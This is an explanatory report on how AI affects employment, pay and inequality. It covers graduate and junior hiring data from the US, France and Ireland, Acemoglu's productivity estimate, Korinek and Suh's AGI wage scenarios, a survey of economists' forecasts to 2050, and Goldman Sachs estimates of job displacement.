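Average outcomes for graduates can hide losses in particular subjects. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their degree subject is to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment rates leave out much of the loss.

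### France and Ireland

French data show a similar pattern under different employment laws. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The drop in hiring therefore overstates the change in the number of people with work.

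Remote work could also explain the fall in junior hiring, in France as well as in the United States. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office occupations fell by 28% and that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. Firms may have hired fewer beginners because they are difficult to train remotely. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of a link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026, but adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only slightly in the ADP data.

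An Irish government report also concluded that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring rather than displacing existing staff, according to Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. Agreement across three countries makes it less likely that the American result reflects something unusual about ADP's customers. It does less to rule out shared causes, since interest rates rose and remote work spread in Europe too.

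Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not should help, but researchers must first identify which firms use it. A US study described by Frank and colleagues counted firms as adopters if they advertised dedicated generative AI jobs. Junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms from 2023. The Danish study, which asked workers directly, found no such difference. Firms that recruit AI specialists may be further along in adopting AI than firms that only encourage chatbot use, or they may be technology companies that were already cutting back.

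### Pay

Pay has changed less than employment. In the ADP data, base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and young people's starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, those in exposed jobs received slightly smaller pay rises, but this was not specific to the young. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects.

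Employers rarely cut wages, so they may hire fewer people first. AI may also remove expert tasks in some jobs and novice tasks in others, so the opposite effects on pay that Autor and Thompson describe could cancel out on average.

Stable pay within an occupation is compatible with the 13% fall in earnings among the most exposed graduates, because payroll records show what people earn once they have the job, while the Census Bureau paper also covers graduates who had to settle for something else. Frank and colleagues also found that the extra pay associated with higher exposure in first jobs shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release. They used a model to estimate salaries from job titles, employers and other details, because LinkedIn profiles do not list them. Graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks AI can do still found work slightly faster than others after the release, which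 suggests that those courses kept some value.

### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Company announcements give a more dramatic picture than any of these data. For example, Gizmodo reports that PwC's global chairman said the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because it now had AI. Critics accuse some employers of "AI washing", or blaming AI for job cuts with other causes, such as weak sales or too much hiring during the pandemic. Employers have an incentive to do this because investors may prefer a company that is modernising to one in trouble.

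The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, the most exposed industries, but that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. AI may still have caused some layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

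Layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. They can include cuts that would have happened without AI, and they leave out most of the junior posts that employers chose not to fill.

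## Forecasts of jobs, wages and inequality

Employment data up to 2026 reflect how firms used the AI available at the time. To make forecasts for 2030 or 2050, economists must also assume how much work AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use AI to do it. Their results depend heavily on both assumptions.

### Acemoglu's small gain

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, makes the best-known case for a small effect. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It implies that the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks. His numbers run as follows:

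1. AI can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, according to exposure ratings.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, the share from the computer vision study. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%, the average from two experiments with AI assistants. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
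4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66%.

That is the gain over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and he expects smaller savings on harder ones.

Later progress has put all three inputs in doubt. The exposure ratings date from 2023 and are too low for today's models. The 23% applies to single-purpose vision systems, not to general-purpose AI. The 27% comes from people working with a chatbot, and an agent that finishes a project alone saves more labour when it succeeds. If, for illustration, AI could affect 40% of tasks, half of them were worth automating, and the labour saving doubled, the gain would be about 5.8%, nearly nine times as large. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites the economists Aghion and Bunel,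 who also started from exposure ratings but made different assumptions about adoption and cost. They estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years. That omission looks more serious now that AI is solving open problems in physics.

A productivity gain doesn't translate directly into a change in the number of jobs. In a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, Acemoglu put net job losses over the next five years at less than 2–4%. He expected larger losses over 10 to 15 years if developers keep investing in AI that replaces workers rather than AI that helps them.

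### Wages when AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens if automation has no such limit. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, and assume that technology automates increasingly complex ones over time.

As long as some tasks still need a person, two opposing forces act on wages. Automation lowers pay by pushing workers into fewer tasks, where they compete with one another. Investment in machines raises pay by increasing output, which makes the remaining human work scarcer and more valuable. By definition, average pay equals labour's share of income times output per worker. If automation cut labour's share from 60% to 30%, investment would have to double output per worker to keep average pay the same.

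Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough and there is always more complex work for people to do. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Employers will then pay people no more than a machine costs to do the same work, and that cost falls as computing gets cheaper. Wages can fall even before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investment expands the economy.

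*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, in which full automation takes 20 years and output growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year. Korinek's slides, published as JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), explain why workers would miss out on this growth. In the industrial age, firms could build more machines but not more workers, so the supply of workers limited output and wages rose as machines multiplied. AGI would remove that limit by letting firms reproduce labour too. Korinek suggests using part of the extra output to compensate workers.

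Other economists reply that new work will appear, as it has before. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads global economics research at Goldman Sachs, says that technology created the positions behind 85% of US job growth over the past 80 years. About 30 million US jobs appear each year and 29 million disappear, so a 5% rise in job creation would provide 15 million extra jobs in ten years. Acemoglu answers that no law of economics makes job creation keep up with job destruction, and that it hasn't kept up for Americans without a college degree since about 1980. New tasks help workers only if AI can't do them as well.

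Jobs are harder to automate when customers prefer a human. If they want a human nurse or musician, a better machine is not a substitute. Suppose labour's share of income fell from 60%, but this preference kept it at 20%, while output per worker grew fivefold. Average pay would still rise by two-thirds. But preferences can change, and Acemoglu thinks younger people are more willing to deal with AI in social roles.

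### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public about the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents first forecast what they thought would happen overall. They then made conditional forecasts, which state what would happen if a given scenario came true. The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, whether or not firms use it:

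- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Economists gave this a 39% chance.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. Economists gave this 47%.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this 14%.

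An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The economists' median forecasts were:

| | Latest figure | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | If rapid, 2030 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% (2025) | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% (2025) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
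| Wealth held by richest 10% | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $83,967 | $93,175 | $87,000 | $100,000 |

The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. Much of its expected fall is due to population ageing rather than AI. To separate the two effects, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expected 59.2% participation in 2050. Participation is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario, a difference of roughly 10 million people and somewhat more than half of the total fall. Unemployment reaches only 6% in the rapid scenario because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

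The median forecasts are very uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives an 80% interval of 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At today's population, the bottom of that range would mean about 26 million fewer people in the labour force than the median forecast.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5%, far below Korinek and Suh's 18%. Their most common reason was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and expected ageing, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains.

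Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed much more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it would arrive. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about outcomes within a given scenario made up about 40% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The two kinds of disagreement are not fully separate, because two people can imagine quite different machines under the same "rapid progress" scenario. The survey form also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past values.

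### If progress is faster than the respondents thought

AI has improved a great deal since the survey closed. In November 2026 the best agent passed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which took professionals an average of about 25 hours. The index covers more than software, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that AI had gone beyond the slow scenario in digital work four years early. The agent's pass rate was still well short of the moderate scenario's "almost all". The index also does not test robots, which all three scenarios include, and Acemoglu estimates that physical tasks make up about half of US work.

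Some forecasters now expect the digital part of the rapid scenario very soon. In spring, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates more than a year earlier (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, it moved them only slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

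Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, so the exact dates deserve little weight. The evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular year.

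Other forecasts put AGI later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. A large expert survey put human-level AI at 2047 and the full automation of labour at 2116. The review explains that full automation also requires firms to deploy the technology, but with a gap of 69 years, the wording of the questions probably matters too.

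Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lower the economists' overall forecast for 2050 from 58.3% to about 56.9%, or by nearly four million people. This rough calculation assumes that the overall figure is a weighted average, with the rapid scenario weighted at 14% and everything else averaging about 58.8%. The forecast changes little because these economists expect even very capable AI to have limited effects.

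The risk of an extreme outcome rises much more. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts put about a 14% chance on labour force participation below 45% in 2050. If the rapid scenario itself has a 14% chance of happening, it adds about 2 percentage points to the overall risk of participation that low. If it has a 50% chance, it adds about 7 points. Earlier arrival would also give workers and governments less time to adjust. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, that would exceed the rapid scenario, and the conditional forecasts might be too mild.

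### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Goldman Sachs starts its forecast from how past technologies affected employment. In October 2026, Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%.

Zhao (赵), in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a Chinese report on the same research, explains how Goldman reached its figure. In the past, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology led to job losses of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and lowered hiring by about 0.2 points. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, which at that rate implies job losses of 7.5% to 9%. The headline figure is the top of this range. Goldman's August 2025 estimate of 6–7% also assumed a 15% rise, so the increase since then reflects a higher estimate of the jobs lost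 for each 1% rise in productivity.

In June, Briggs described the 9% as 15 million workers over ten years and expected nearly all of them to find other work eventually. The rise in unemployment depends heavily on how quickly the productivity gains arrive. Each 1% gain has raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for about two years. If AI's gains were spread over a decade, each year's gain would add about half a point, consistent with Briggs's forecast that unemployment would rise by less than one point in any year. If they all came within three years, each year's gain would add 1.5 to 2 points before the previous increase had faded.

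Briggs also expects the losses to cluster in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during expansions and fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Goldman studied 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technology, including proofreaders and travel agents. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by about 4% more for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Job losses from AI could plausibly follow this pattern, but the evidence comes from a handful of recessions, and Goldman chose the 25 occupations because technology had hit them hardest.

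If Briggs is right, stable employment figures during a period of growth are weak evidence that AI will do little harm. In most of the 25 occupations, people leaving or losing their jobs explained more of the decline than reduced hiring did. With AI so far, the gap for young workers seems to come mainly from reduced hiring, so a recession could add a kind of job loss that barely appears in the current data. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expected the low-hiring, low-firing labour market to last another year.

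### Who would get the gains

Average pay can hold steady or rise while labour's share of income falls, if output per worker grows enough. If labour's share dropped from 55.5% to 45%, as economists expect by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, output per worker would have to rise by 23% to keep average pay unchanged. They also forecast productivity growth of 3–4% a year in that scenario, which would produce that rise in six or seven years.

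Households above the median would still receive most of the extra income. The economists' growth forecasts imply that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their overall forecast, but they expected median household income to be only 7% higher. They answered the two questions separately, so the figures may not fit together exactly. AI experts expected faster growth than the economists, at 5.3% a year, but a lower median household income of $95,000. They also expected labour's share to fall further, to 40%. The richest tenth of US households last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Superforecasters expected the share to be lower, at 75% in 2050, even if progress is rapid.

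Acemoglu expects wider pay gaps among workers too. He thinks the most vulnerable workers are the eight or nine million Americans in customer service and back-office jobs, who are not highly paid and would often have to accept lower wages elsewhere. Pay gaps could narrow if AI replaced well-paid managers instead, but he thinks this is less likely because managers can usually find other good jobs. AI may still narrow gaps within an occupation by helping the less experienced workers most.

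Forecasts of inequality between countries mostly give its direction, not its size. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in highly exposed countries. Over ten years, that would raise output per worker by 4% to 14%. Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, so they face less displacement but also stand to gain less. Karger and colleagues also cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that AI could concentrate profits in the most developed economies and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up in the ways they did in the last century. For example, a country that sells call-centre work abroad could lose that work to a foreign company's AI, and its government would find that company's profits harder to tax than local wages.
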